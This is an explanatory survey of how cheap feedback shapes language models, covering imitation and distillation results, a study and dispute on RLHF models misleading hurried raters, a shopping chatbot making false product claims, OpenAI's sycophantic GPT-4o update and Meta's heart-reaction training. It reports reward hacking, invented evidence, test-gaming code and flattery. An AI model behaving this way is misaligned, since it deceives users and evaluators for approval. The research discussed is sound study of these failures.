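On this view, imitation can even do harm by teaching the smaller model to guess. When ChatGPT's answer contains a fact that the smaller model does not know, training pushes the smaller model to answer confidently anyway. The researchers credit this argument to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, among others.

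Copying ChatGPT's manner did have one clear benefit. The imitation models produced less toxic text as they trained on more data, because they learned from it to decline questionable requests. But on the benchmarks, a larger base model helped far more than additional imitation data, so the paper recommends that open-source developers work on better base models.

It also lists reasons why this conclusion might be wrong. ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions during its own training, which would inflate its scores. The models had only copied ChatGPT's outputs, and using ChatGPT as a source of feedback in reinforcement learning might have worked better. The researchers had also collected their data in simple ways, which others might improve on.

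### Better data and the DeepSeek-R1 students

Microsoft's Orca followed in June 2023 as a direct reply. Its developers argued that earlier imitators had picked up style because they had learned from shallow answers, and trained a 13B model on GPT-4's step-by-step explanations instead. The makers of Lion, another imitator of ChatGPT, used an adversarial form of distillation (training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs). *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) defends Lion against the "false promise" verdict by arguing that it improved on earlier imitation models, but concedes that it still lagged behind ChatGPT on intricate reasoning.

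A much stronger challenge came in January 2025 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. It then fine-tuned smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on 800,000 samples generated with R1. This second step used no reinforcement learning, so the smaller models were trained by imitation in the same sense as the 2023 models.

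| Model | AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

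All these tests are scored against known answers or by running the model's code, so easily impressed raters cannot explain the results. The 7B student is the same size as the smaller LLaMA of 2023, yet it beat GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models a few months earlier, by 46 points in mathematics. DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32B Qwen model, but imitating R1 worked better on every benchmark.

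The uneven gains fit the 2023 explanation. In contest mathematics, which depends mainly on careful working, even the 1.5B student beat GPT-4o. In graduate-level science, which also requires a lot of knowledge, the 7B student only matched GPT-4o, and the 1.5B student was 16 points behind.

DeepSeek also had much more data. In a separate test on contest mathematics, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. If its training samples averaged even a quarter of that, they totaled about 1.8 billion tokens, roughly twelve times the largest dataset in the Berkeley study.

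### Whether students copy reasoning or only its form

Working through intermediate steps often makes an answer more correct, unlike a bulleted list or a confident tone, so a student model may get more answers right just by copying the form of its teacher's reasoning. The benchmarks in *DeepSeek-R1* cannot separate this effect from a deeper transfer of ability. Several later studies have tried to separate the two.

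*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) examined models that can run with a "thinking" mode on or off. One 7B model gained 3.6 points when it learned from itself and 13.8 when it learned from a thinking version of the same model. The paper attributes such gains to the student model picking up the thinking mode. Even with thinking switched off, some students printed the marker that normally ends a stretch of thinking, which showed that they were still using the mode.

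Student models also closely copy the details of their teacher's style. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model initially backtracked at least once in every chemistry problem. After training on 40,000 solutions from Kimi K3, a larger model, it backtracked in 12.6% of problems. Kimi K3 had backtracked in 10.6% of the training solutions.

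Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, asked whether a student learns to solve new problems or only solves familiar ones more reliably. They distinguished accuracy, the chance of a correct answer in one attempt, from capability, the chance of at least one correct answer in many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* each time, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model with only 1% accuracy on a problem therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

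To isolate the effect of reasoning style, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5B model only on problems it could already solve at least once in 256 attempts, using solutions written by a stronger model. Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 60% to 68%, but it did not solve a wider range of problems when given enough attempts. The trained model never solved 7 of the 18 test problems that the original model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts. DeepSeek's 1.5B student model failed on only 2 of them, and it solved 70.0% of the problems in a recent contest within 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the original model. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can do only when it brings in new knowledge.

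The comparison does not quite establish that. DeepSeek's student had a different teacher and 800,000 training samples, while the style-only student had at most 30,000, so the amount of training could matter as much as new knowledge. The contest has only 30 problems, so the difference between 70.0% and 56.7% is four problems. The models were also small, and the study covered only mathematics.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that imitation can transfer a skill. Reinforcement learning had raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on new problems from 62.6% to 74.8%. When they trained the original model on the improved model's correct answers, it reached 74.2%, compared with only 63.4% when they trained it on its own correct answers. The improved model had started out identical to the original, so the gain cannot have come from a larger model's knowledge of facts.

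The most critical of these studies, *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people needed for the same problems. The first idiom in its title is about a man who tries to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan, fails, and forgets how he used to walk. R1 tended to write more on problems that took people longer (a correlation of 0.64). The correlation was much weaker for models trained to imitate R1 (0.34), and weaker than for comparable models without this training (0.53). Hu and colleagues conclude that the imitating models had learned to write at length but not to judge when a problem needed it.

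The students' effort may well be misdirected, but their improvement was real. In the same study, they averaged 90.0% correct answers, against 85.7% for the comparison models. On formal syllogisms, the difference was 96.4% to 83.9%. However, three of the six students did slightly worse than their counterparts on problems of everyday causal judgement.

In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) looked for the teacher's influence in each sentence of distilled models' answers to problems outside the training data. They calculated how likely the teacher and the student before distillation each were to write the sentence, and attributed it to the teacher if the teacher was much more likely to write it. Such sentences appeared throughout the distilled models' answers and were more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

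This is only a correlation, so Liu and colleagues ran an experiment. Where a teacher had answered a training question several times, they kept the answer with the most teacher-like sentences. Students trained on these answers scored 1.7 to 2.5 points higher on average than students trained on randomly chosen ones. In one of the four set-ups, they also tried keeping the longest answer, which produced 1.7 of the 2.5 points. Most of the benefit there may therefore have come from giving the student more working to learn from.

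*Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites earlier findings that small models can struggle to learn from a much stronger model's reasoning, even when that reasoning is correct. It proposes testing for this by giving the student model the first part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish the rest.

### Which of the 2023 conclusions still hold

"False promise" was too strong as a general verdict on imitation. Models distilled from R1 improved on the same kinds of mathematics and programming tests that had revealed the weaknesses of models trained to imitate ChatGPT. But the body of the 2023 paper was more careful than its title. It held that the methods of the time could close the gap only with an "unwieldy amount of imitation data" or with better base models, and DeepSeek had both far more data and better base models. The 1.5B model that Kim and colleagues started from solved about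 60% of its mathematics test before any distillation.

The advice to improve base models has held up well. Among DeepSeek's Qwen students, accuracy in contest mathematics rose with every increase in model size, but none matched R1. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

The reasoning results are less relevant to the finding on facts, because they mostly concern problems that a model can work out. A closer parallel is *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), which trained very small models to summarise texts. Students of a reasoning model wrote significantly better summaries than students of an ordinary model of the same size, but their summaries were no more faithful to the source. 73.1% of them passed the faithfulness check, against 77.8% for the other students, a difference that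 was not statistically significant. Someone who graded only the writing would have seen the improvement and had no reason to suspect that accuracy had not improved too.

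## Reinforcement learning from hurried raters and the dispute over its results

Nobody checked how many false answers crowd workers had accepted when they gave the ChatGPT imitators high ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) checked this for models trained by reinforcement learning. They gave people a few minutes to decide whether each output was correct, then compared the verdicts with known answers. Raters approved more of the models' outputs after training, but hardly any more were correct. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025. In December 2025, three researchers who had tried to build on it reported faults in its training code, and they doubt that its results apply to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

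### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues separate three things that people often call "the reward". The true reward is whether the output is correct, as experts with unlimited time would judge it. The human reward is the verdict of one person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that verdict, such as a reward model's score.

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its training reward without raising the true reward. People often notice it, as when a summarisation system trained to score well on an automatic measure called ROUGE produced barely readable summaries. Wen and colleagues asked whether a model could also learn tricks that work on people, even though it receives no verdicts from them during training. They thought it might, because reward models pick up the biases of the people they learn from. They called this effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands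 for "unintended", to distinguish it from earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately prompted or trained models to deceive.

### The tasks and the raters

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. Three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct answers. The second task used APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's unit tests, which check its output for particular inputs. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

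The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters in three set-ups, two of them for the reading task. One of these two used a "task-specific" reward model, trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments from an earlier study of AI debate. The other used a "general" reward model, trained on the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

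The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The rule was meant to imitate raters in a pilot study, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Its correlation with the raters' verdicts (0.59) was higher than that of the full set of tests (0.49) and almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

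The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the whole passage. The ten programming raters were students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, but dropped those who cheated, were careless or tended to agree blindly with the model. Reading raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The raters were therefore better qualified than most crowd workers and had an incentive to judge carefully.

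### More approval for wrong outputs

The raters judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written them.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
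| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The approval formula, *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*, makes it possible to work out where the extra approval came from. Raters err when they reject a correct output or accept a wrong one, so

error rate = *p*·(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)·*f*

The raters' approval rate and error rate add up to *p* + 2(1 − *p*)·*f*, where *p* is the share of outputs that are correct and *f* is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve. If *p* stays the same, the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, (1 − *p*)·*f*, must rise by half the combined rise in the two rates. For programs, that is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14 points, so wrong programs account for practically all the extra approval. With the general reward on the reading task, wrong answers account for about 8 of the 9 points of extra approval.

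The task-specific reward did more harm. Approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points, while approved correct answers fell by about 5. The raters were then wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These figures assume that training did not change correctness. A change of two points in *p* would shift each of them by one point. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Across all wrong answers, the general reward's totals imply a smaller but still large rise of about 17 points, rather than 23.5.

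Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible raters could not have produced the result. Raters also did not try less hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after its training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

Cheap labels can apparently miss a real gain as well as show a false one. The researchers also trained models directly on the true reward and had people judge 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, this training rewarded correct choices but did not improve the arguments, so raters often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure.

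### What misled the raters

The raters explained their verdicts in writing, and Wen and colleagues used these explanations to study why wrong outputs had become more convincing. On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions were more plausible afterwards. In an argument about open-access journals, the trained model made up statistics, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. It also supported wrong answers with real quotations, which a rater could find in the passage. The trained model usually defended the same answer throughout, whereas the original sometimes switched from one answer to the other.

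On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the problem's official tests, while the original model's passed 58.3%. The rater approved the worse program because the better one failed the first test the rater tried. Training had rewarded programs for passing easy tests, which were mostly the kind raters wrote.

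The trained model's code was also harder to read. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled branching, so raters who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests. Raters often began by looking for code that might crash on unusual inputs, such as code that could read past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these obvious mistakes. Wen and colleagues measured the changes in program structure across all the incorrect programs, but for most of the other tactics they gave selected examples and did not report how often each occurred.

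An automatic detector did no better than the raters. The researchers tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The probe had been almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than guessing on the new models.

### How much of the error came from haste

To read a 5,000-token passage (roughly 3,700 words) in three minutes, a rater would have to read more than 1,200 words a minute, several times the normal speed. The raters therefore had to skim or search for relevant lines, and they could use the model's argument as a shortcut. Even before reinforcement learning, they were wrong on 41% to 43% of the reading questions, compared with about half if they had guessed.

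Haste probably explains much of that poor starting point, since people without a time limit had agreed on the correct answers. But those people also worked in groups of three to five and saw no misleading argument. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their study cannot show how many errors another ten minutes would have prevented.

The time limit was the same before and after training, so it can't alone explain the increase in errors. It may have made the raters easier for the trained model's arguments and programs to mislead. The hurried raters also supplied none of the training data. The task-specific reward was based on verdicts from people whom the earlier study had told to do their best, with no time limit. Chatbot Arena's visitors can also take as long as they like, though Wen and colleagues suspect they often take about a minute.

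### Faults in the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR's 2026 blog track. They had meant to extend the experiment with feedback from AI models. When they ran the original code on the reading task with the general reward, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. But their trained models each chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original team's starting model chose B in 88.5% of cases.

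The cause appeared to be missing information. The code gave the model only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough to determine the answer, and it judged that 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories did not. This estimate itself relies on a model's judgment. They checked that GPT-4o could answer 95% and 92% of the questions correctly from the full text, though answering a question is not quite the same task as judging whether a text contains enough to answer it. The estimate is still believable, since about nine-tenths of the average story was missing.

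The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, shows that when two outputs earn equal reward, an arbitrarily small bonus for some other feature is enough to make one of them the better choice for the model. Here, a true and a false argument that sounded equally good would earn the same reward, so any extra polish would make one the better choice, whether or not it was true.

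A model in this position usually could not determine the right answer, and finding it would not have increased its reward, so its best strategy was to pick a letter and argue well. Chandna and colleagues think this puts the experiment closer to the earlier studies that induced deception on purpose than to the "standard RLHF pipeline" that the paper claims to examine. They also object that the paper never mentions these restrictions. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it leaves the story out of the trained model's inputs too, so a reader could not have learned much from the omission.

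On the programming task, the code truncated between 30% and 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense programs that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not test this, and say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect on programs.

### What happened after the repairs

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the reading task for the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. In a further run, they kept the new model and instructions but withheld the full story.

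| Set-up | Story | Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Shortened for the model, hidden from the reward model | Rose | Fell slightly |
| All repairs | Complete for both | Rose | Rose from 49% to 72% |
| New model and instructions only | Shortened for the model, hidden from the reward model | Rose | Stayed close to guessing |

The second row is good evidence that the missing stories kept accuracy low. The same general method taught the model to answer correctly when it had a full story to read and a reward model that could check the argument against that story.

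The third row is more awkward for both sides. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, and by that definition it had already disappeared in this run, even though the stories were still missing. Changing the model and the instructions was enough to remove it, so their claim that the hacking was "entirely due to" the missing information can't be right as it stands. They reply that a result that vanishes after such changes is fragile anyway.

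But an apparent gain can occur without a fall in accuracy. In the original experiment with the general reward, accuracy fell only from about 52% to 50%. If the reward rises while accuracy stays near 50%, people could still approve of the model more even though it is no more accurate than before. Only human raters could show whether this happened in the third run, and Chandna and colleagues did not recruit any.

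The main limit of their challenge is that they tested only one of the three set-ups and measured training reward and accuracy, but not human approval. They argue that a model must fool its reward model before it can learn to fool people, so preventing the first should prevent the second. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also did not rerun the set-up with the task-specific reward, where raters had become less accurate than chance, even though its reward model was not given the story either. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, which was as much as their academic budget allowed.

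### The original team's reply

Chandna and colleagues published a response from the original team with their online post. In it, the team says that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a system built to show a problem so that researchers can study it. They still call the effect on people unintended, because they had not prompted the model to deceive, shown it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception.

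They also defend the set-up as realistic, arguing that a reward model without the story fairly imitates a person in a hurry, who can't check a long article either. They cite earlier studies of AI debate in which the human judges did not have the full text. They defend shortening the stories on the grounds that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford the computing power to avoid it.

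The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing. Someone with three minutes and the full text can search for a quotation and find that it is invented, while a reward model without the text cannot. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier studies had other help, such as opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations. Raters' lack of time also does not justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer, a separate restriction that left the model no honest way to do well.

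The two sides agree more about the general risk than about this experiment. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. They doubt that the study shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF with hired raters, and think its reported effects are probably much inflated. The original team concedes that leading laboratories may be able to train on full texts, that intention is a matter of degree, and that people can reasonably disagree about where to draw the line.

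The criticism leaves the measurements of the raters largely intact. The raters had the full story, unlike either model, and they accepted many more wrong answers after training. It is unclear how often a normal training process would produce a model that misleads people this well. The programming result is less in doubt because the critics barely tested it, but a rule based on two easy tests is also very different from the preference data that most developers use.

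### Later experiments with better-informed models

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study with the repaired code. The closest later work, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), avoids one of the disputed faults because its model had the facts it needed. *RLHS* trained chatbots to advise customers on purchases, using a table of each product's features that the customer could not see. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product and rated the conversation, so the ratings were cheap labels from a model judge.

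The researchers also scored each purchase. Buying nothing scored 0, and a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored between 0 and 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. As training went on, satisfaction rose steadily while the average purchase score fell below zero, so the simulated customers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three on offer had it, but the trained chatbot claimed that two of them did.

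This supports part of the original argument. A judge may reward false claims simply because the judge lacks information, even when the model has the correct information. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but on a shopping test the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

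Liang and colleagues then delayed the judge's rating until it had been shown whether the chosen product had met the customer's needs. The judge had no more expertise than before, but purchase scores now rose during training along with satisfaction. In an online study with real people, chatbots trained this way also led to better purchases and more satisfied customers than chatbots trained on immediate ratings.

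## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: user approval and the testers' doubts

The simulated customers in Liang and colleagues' first experiment rated a chatbot's advice before they knew how their purchase had turned out. ChatGPT's users are in the same position when they click thumbs-up on a reply they have just read. In April 2025 OpenAI added these clicks to the rewards it used to train an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users in a trial liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some of its testers had doubts. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to gain approval by agreeing with users or flattering them when it should not.

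### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its model updates with several rewards. The rewards reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published principles for how its models should behave. The model's behavior depends on how these rewards are weighted, so adding a new one can weaken the influence of the others.

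The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the problem. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had simply blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

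Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the teams who investigated the update also concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Their article draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### Good test results and a failed "vibe check"

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, testing the model on fixed sets of requests in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving different versions of the model to different groups of users. OpenAI's A/B tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the version OpenAI later released, known internally as HH, and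 were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI was therefore judging the model partly by the same kind of easily collected user feedback it had used in training, so users' taste for flattery could affect both. The offline evaluations did not depend on users' approval, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. Tests with known answers had exposed the weaknesses of the ChatGPT imitators, but here they did not reveal the problem because they did not measure sycophancy.

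The company also had people try each new model in what it called "vibe checks". OpenAI describes these testers as experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well. That makes them experts in how a chatbot should behave, though not necessarily in the subjects users ask about, such as health or relationships. Some of them said the new model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the trial had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

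Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but never raised it formally.

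The episode is weaker evidence for expert judgement than it may seem. OpenAI did not publish the size of the preference in the A/B test or any score from the testers, so outsiders cannot compare the two. It also did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If they often had, being right once would be little reason to trust their judgement.

### Release and withdrawal

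OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By the weekend users were complaining about excessive and inappropriate praise, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also described more serious faults, saying the model had encouraged users' doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse.

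Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, also had the problem. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

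The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. But the harmful conversations it describes took place throughout the spring and summer, so the total doesn't measure the harm done by an update that lasted only a few days.

OpenAI did not publish ratings from the days after release, so it isn't clear that users as a whole stopped liking the new version. The complaints came from the most vocal users, who could see on social media that ChatGPT was praising everyone, while a user in the A/B test saw only ChatGPT's replies to them. Compliments may also please at first but irritate when repeated.

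### Why agreement earns approval

A thumbs-up records how satisfied a user feels at that moment. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can tell immediately whether the reply is encouraging, but can't yet know whether the advice is good. The user is also the person being flattered, unlike a paid annotator. A model can therefore win more approval by agreeing with users, without giving them better advice.

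Anthropic researchers had found signs of this problem two years earlier. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

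Crowd workers, too, usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up. A user who did hold the belief might be even harder to persuade. But ordinary flattery would probably win less often than these sycophantic answers, which were unusually convincing because the researchers had generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

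A simple way to optimise for a reward model's score is to generate many answers and pick the one it scores highest. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer that Claude 2's reward model scored highest was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. Using a judge that always preferred truthful answers would have reduced this to about 25%. In other tests, where the model had no such instructions, picking the highest-scoring answer made some kinds of sycophancy less common, so optimising for the score does not always make sycophancy worse.

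More recent experiments tested how sycophantic advice affects the people who receive it. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants and published them in *Science*. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict, yet they preferred such models. In one of the experiments, according to KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict in which they might have been in the wrong. The study did not establish who was at fault in each conflict, so the participants who refused to apologise may not all have been making a mistake.

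Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) argue in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that the preference for agreement is weaker than this suggests. They had a model grade how much each answer in three large collections of human preferences agreed with the user. For each collection, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points for crowd workers' choices and 8.6 for votes on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, but only 1.5 for Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

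They also point out that agreement is often right, since many users' claims are true. But when the judge classified a moral or interpersonal claim as invalid, the difference rose to 23.4 points among the leaderboard's voters, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable answers. The judge matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of a test set, so its errors may explain part of the smaller differences.

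### Meta's training on "love" reactions

Even a weak preference can change a model a good deal if training rewards it repeatedly. OpenAI did not publish the effect of its thumbs-up reward, but Meta had run a similar experiment on its own chatbot, which Han, Chen and colleagues describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Meta AI's users can attach a heart emoji to a reply, and they do so for only about one reply in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely a reply was to receive one.

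They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million requests from real users.

| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received, against baseline | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
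| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The models had learned to say goodbye because users often add a heart to the last message of a friendly conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the aggressive version used the word almost four times as often as the baseline. It sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not asked to leave. Its tone also became more cheerful. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

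Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's score has no natural zero. Under the logistic formula for reward models, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. Han and colleagues claim in their introduction "up to a 28% increase" in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version that gained 28% also lost the most helpfulness.

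The helpfulness score itself comes from a model of annotators' preferences, and the paper gives no measure of factual accuracy for the three versions. It says the reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies. Meta therefore considered it useful only for tone and style, and recommended combining it with separate checks on factuality and safety.

The moderate version's 9.7% gain in hearts is also uncertain. At one heart per 1,000 replies, it amounts to about 97 extra hearts per million replies. The researchers' 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%, and they calculated it as if every request were independent. But Meta assigned whole users to each version, so a few users who give many hearts could shift the result. The 28% gain is much less likely to be due to chance.

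### OpenAI's changes and sycophancy since

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now block a launch even if the A/B test results were good. The company also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

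OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if users judged advice after seeing its results, as the customers did in Liang and colleagues' second experiment. Return visits are a less reliable measure, since HH had apparently raised those too. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company still paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. It also says that the company had "changed how we use feedback", but doesn't explain how, so it is unclear whether thumbs-up clicks still serve as a reward.

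User signals remained part of the system in GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the router, which chooses the model that answers each request, is trained on users' preferences, measured correctness and other signals. OpenAI also added a reward for avoiding sycophancy when training the models themselves. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main model's sycophancy score was 0.052, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

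These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the company had trained the model on a sycophancy score. If it used the same grader for the evaluation, part of the improvement could reflect a better fit to that grader. But two outside studies also found progress, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Those are the most dangerous forms of sycophancy, and a model could improve on them while still overpraising a business plan.

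OpenAI suspected that memory made the problem worse in some cases, and memory remains a risk. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users also missed ChatGPT's old manner and found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT warned employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

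## Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 variant tuned for its voters

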